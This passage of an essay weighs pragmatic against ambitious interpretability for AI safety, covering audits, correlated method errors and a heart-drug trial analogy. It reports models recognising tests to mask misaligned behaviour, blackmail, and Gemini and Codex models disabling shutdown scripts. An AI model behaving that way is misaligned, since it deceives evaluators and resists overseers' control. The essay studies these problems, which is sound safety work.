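In a December 2025 essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, gave two more reasons to seek a fuller understanding of models. The first is an analogy with debugging. A programmer who prints out a few values learns a little at a time and is easily misled, while one who uses a debugger can find several mistaken assumptions at once. The second is that the better researchers understand why a safety method works on today's models, the more likely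 they are to know when it will stop working on later ones.

Someone with a nearly complete explanation could run it in place of the network. If the explanation covers 99.9% of what the network does, and a mechanism for deceiving people is in the other 0.1%, the replacement leaves that mechanism out. This works in the exception example, because a program that adds modulo 113 gets 41 + 87 right. But Anthropic's replacement models for language models are far less accurate than that, and adding the error terms back also restores anything hidden in those terms.

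### The pragmatic case

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to think that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. In 2025 he argued that it would not reliably detect deception in advanced AI. He accepts the usual criticism of behavioural tests, but thinks that people have failed to scrutinise internal methods in the same way. Those methods also have errors, and researchers who find no deception circuit can't tell whether they have missed one. Nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%. Nanda doubts that any current approach will make safeguards highly reliable without a breakthrough.

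Nanda's alternative is to combine several imperfect methods. Wiblin (2025), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised his view as being that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) turned this view into a research policy. Nanda's team gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks and now judges its work by "proxy tasks" with measurable results, such as discovering a goal planted in a model. The team tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

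The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested. Subtracting this direction while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model, and years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced anything better for this task.

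The result is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem. The direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but thinks it unlikely.

In another case, the team didn't need internal evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing a set of maths problems took priority. When the team told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

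Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Two of the leading laboratories in ambitious interpretability have therefore stopped treating it as their main aim. This is some evidence that full understanding is hard to achieve, but it doesn't show whether strong assurance is possible without it.

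*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the change. It argues that if interpretability always has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, researchers will continue only the work that passes that test, which may not be the work that produces understanding.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers should be looking for mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, and that it may be impossible to compress so many weights into an account that a person can follow. They would start with patterns across many neurons that represent concepts such as honesty, much as a meteorologist can track a storm without following every molecule.

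This is close to what the pragmatists do in practice, since the direction that Lindsey's team subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is such a pattern. This approach is good for studying what a model does often. But a pattern found by comparing honest answers with dishonest ones will capture the kinds of dishonesty in the examples, and a rare mechanism could bypass it as easily as it could bypass a list of features.

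### How much reliability is enough?

Part of the disagreement comes from people making different claims. Amodei hopes to detect most problems, while Nanda doubts that anyone can be 99.9% sure of preventing a catastrophe, and both could be right.

It is reasonable to require 99.9% confidence that a model won't cause a catastrophe. A developer that releases ten models a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing one, runs a risk of about 1% a year. But cutting a model's risk from 4% to 2% is well worth doing, even though a 2% risk is still unsafe. The pragmatists are most convincing about what researchers should do next, while their opponents have a stronger case about what it would take to release a very capable model with confidence.

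### Do different methods miss the same problems?

Suppose that behavioural tests miss a share *m*₁ of models with hidden objectives and an internal method misses a share *m*₂. If ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss, the chance that both fail on the same model is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Suppose two methods each miss 20% of models with a hidden objective. If their errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), 4% of these models get past both methods. If ρ is 0.5, 12% do, and if ρ is 1, the second method adds nothing and 20% do. For an evaluator who starts with a 10% probability of a hidden objective and never gets false alarms, two clean results lower that probability to 0.4% if ρ is 0, 1.3% if ρ is 0.5 and 2.2% if ρ is 1.

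Three independent methods that each miss 20% would lower the probability to just under 0.1%. A few mediocre methods could therefore give very strong assurance if their errors were independent, but nobody has shown that those errors are. The same people, with the same suspicions, often write the tests and choose which features to examine. A model that behaves honestly because it has recognised a test will also get past a deception probe. Researchers could estimate ρ for planted objectives by trying several methods on the same model organisms and counting the objectives that every method misses, but they would still be guessing about ρ for objectives that arise naturally.

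Nanda's target of 90% of concepts 90% of the time has a similar problem. Suppose a model represents the concept of sabotage on ten separate occasions. If sabotage is among the concepts the method detects 90% of the time, the chance of missing all ten is one in ten billion. But if it is among the other 10% of concepts, the method misses it every time. More observations therefore can't reduce the overall chance of missing sabotage below 10%.

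A portfolio of methods also gets weaker if one of the methods does. In 2025 Nanda thought it was easier to make progress by reading models' written reasoning than through interpretability. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes make internal methods more necessary, but also leave less other evidence to compensate for their mistakes.

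### Does a partial explanation carry over?

A Google DeepMind team thinks networks have some readable structure, which shows the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter. Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the readable structure, and the team is content to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects. This is sensible for explaining what a model usually does. But the extra unit in the exception example belongs to the tail, so ignoring the tail would mean ignoring the error.

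An explanation that is right for one model may also fail for another. After the Gemini experiment, Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the instructions clearly prioritised shutdown. Confusion explained Gemini's behaviour but evidently not all of the Codex models' resistance. Google DeepMind could only speculate why, because it can't examine those models' internals.

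Gao would expect a deeper explanation to carry over better. His team's account of the bracket circuit did carry over to ordinary models, but it covers only one simple behaviour, and the models were of similar ability.

### What doctors learned about mechanisms

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally takes two kinds of evidence. One is evidence that the cause changes how often the effect occurs, which often comes from trials or from comparing groups of people. The other is evidence of a mechanism that connects the two. A difference between groups isn't enough by itself, because it may be due to something else, such as the habits of people who choose to take a drug. Even a real mechanism may have no overall benefit if another one cancels it out or does greater harm, so scientists also need evidence of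 a difference.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how serious the second mistake can be. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. CAST compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Debra Echt and others reported in 1991 that, after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo (3.5%).

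The trial admitted only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, so the drugs did what the mechanism predicted. But they also increased deaths from disturbed heart rhythm or cardiac arrest, which killed 43 patients on a drug and 16 on the placebo.

A safety team could make the same mistake by treating a sign of a problem as the problem itself. According to Google DeepMind, several of the directions that Lindsey's team tried completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not bring out the blackmail that other directions did. Measuring only the model's remarks would have made all these directions seem equally good. CAST is a reason to measure the outcome that matters as well as the step that is supposed to lead to it.

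AI researchers have one advantage over doctors: they can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a change, while doctors cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. But CAST worked because deaths are easy to count and were common among its patients. It would almost certainly have missed a harm that affected one person in a million, and no safety team can run a trial that counts catastrophes. A model may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test, whereas the patients' hearts did not beat differently because of the trial.

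The claims to be established also differ. Russo and Williamson were writing about positive causal claims, such as "this drug prevents deaths". "Safety training made this model refuse" is one, and both sorts of evidence would support it. The claim that no input in *X* leads to sabotage is of a different kind, and medicine rarely tries to prove anything so strong about a drug. Regulators approve a drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks, then watch for rare harms once people are taking it. This is a good model for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it can't show that a danger is absent.

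Some philosophers, including Jeremy Howick, reject the thesis because a good enough trial can show that a treatment works before anyone knows how. That seems right, and it applies to AI as well. A developer can show that a model rarely makes arithmetic mistakes in ordinary use without knowing the mechanism.

### What should auditors ask for?

Seth and Sankarapu have the most specific proposal for combining the two sorts of evidence. A developer would make a claim of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", for example that it refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. As well as the usual test results, it would supply:

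- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, and ranks a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time;
- a patching experiment that identifies parts of the network the behaviour depends on, with an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations;
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction, or the circuit, appeared during safety training and not before.

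An outside evaluator would repeat the work on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, within a fixed compute limit such as one day on one high-end chip, and would publish the result even if it was a failure. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of tests isn't yet feasible on the largest models.

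Publishing failures and letting someone other than the developer set the minimum thresholds are good ideas, but the thresholds are rather low. If a probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for positive and negative examples, a probe that just reaches 95% would catch only half of the positive examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The three lines of evidence also may not be independent. If the harmful prompts in the examples were longer than the harmless ones, a probe could learn to detect length, and the comparison of the model before and after training would use the same faulty probe.

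A bigger problem is that the pilot accepts only claims that an evaluator can settle using held-out examples. This excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, the kind of claim Seth and Sankarapu consider hardest to support. They say what would count against their approach, including a finding that these internal tests distinguish aligned models from subtly misaligned ones no better than good behavioural tests do. AuditBench, in which prompting tools beat internal ones, is an early sign that this may be true, although it used different internal tools.

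*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* (2026) sets eight requirements that cover the whole audit process. Experts in medicine, law or finance define what counts as safe in their field. Technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits, then translate them into the experts' terms and estimate how much the explanation covers. If the auditors correct a fault, they must check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects. The paper concludes that current methods fail to meet two of the requirements: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage.

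Having subject experts define safety first avoids the common mistake of explaining whatever is easiest to explain. Requiring corrections to last is also important, since further training can undo them. Estimating coverage is the hardest part, because auditors can't say that an explanation covers 95% of a model's unsafe behaviour without knowing how much unsafe behaviour there is, including any that nobody has seen.

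Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging explanations rather than models:

- attribution faithfulness: whether the parts that a method calls important really have the effects it assigns to them;
- completeness: how much of the behaviour, or of the variation in activations, the explanation accounts for;
- stability: whether the findings survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a rewording of the input;
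- causal validity: whether removing the parts disrupts the behaviour, whether they can produce it alone, and whether interfering with them leaves other behaviours intact;
- human interpretability: whether people predict the model's behaviour, or repair its mistakes, better with the explanation than without it.

They want researchers to report all five, along with failures and comparisons with simpler methods. This would make it harder to publicize a high faithfulness score while omitting the other results. It would also require a lot of resources. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any pass mark may be arbitrary.

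An auditor who applied these measures mechanically could also go wrong. The sufficiency score divides the network's performance with only the explained parts active by its full performance. For the exception network without its extra unit, this is 12,769/12,768, so leaving the fault out of the explanation raises the score slightly above 100%. The stability test could lead an auditor to dismiss a genuine finding as unreliable, because a hidden trigger might work only with one exact phrase, and a finding about it would then fail the test when the phrase was reworded.

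Auditors will also need to know when an explanation they relied on has gone out of date. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, 2026) proposes reviewing interpretability results continuously and recording which arguments each claim depends on. If a safety case had relied on the 2023 account of how networks add modulo 113, its owners would have had to revisit the case several times since.
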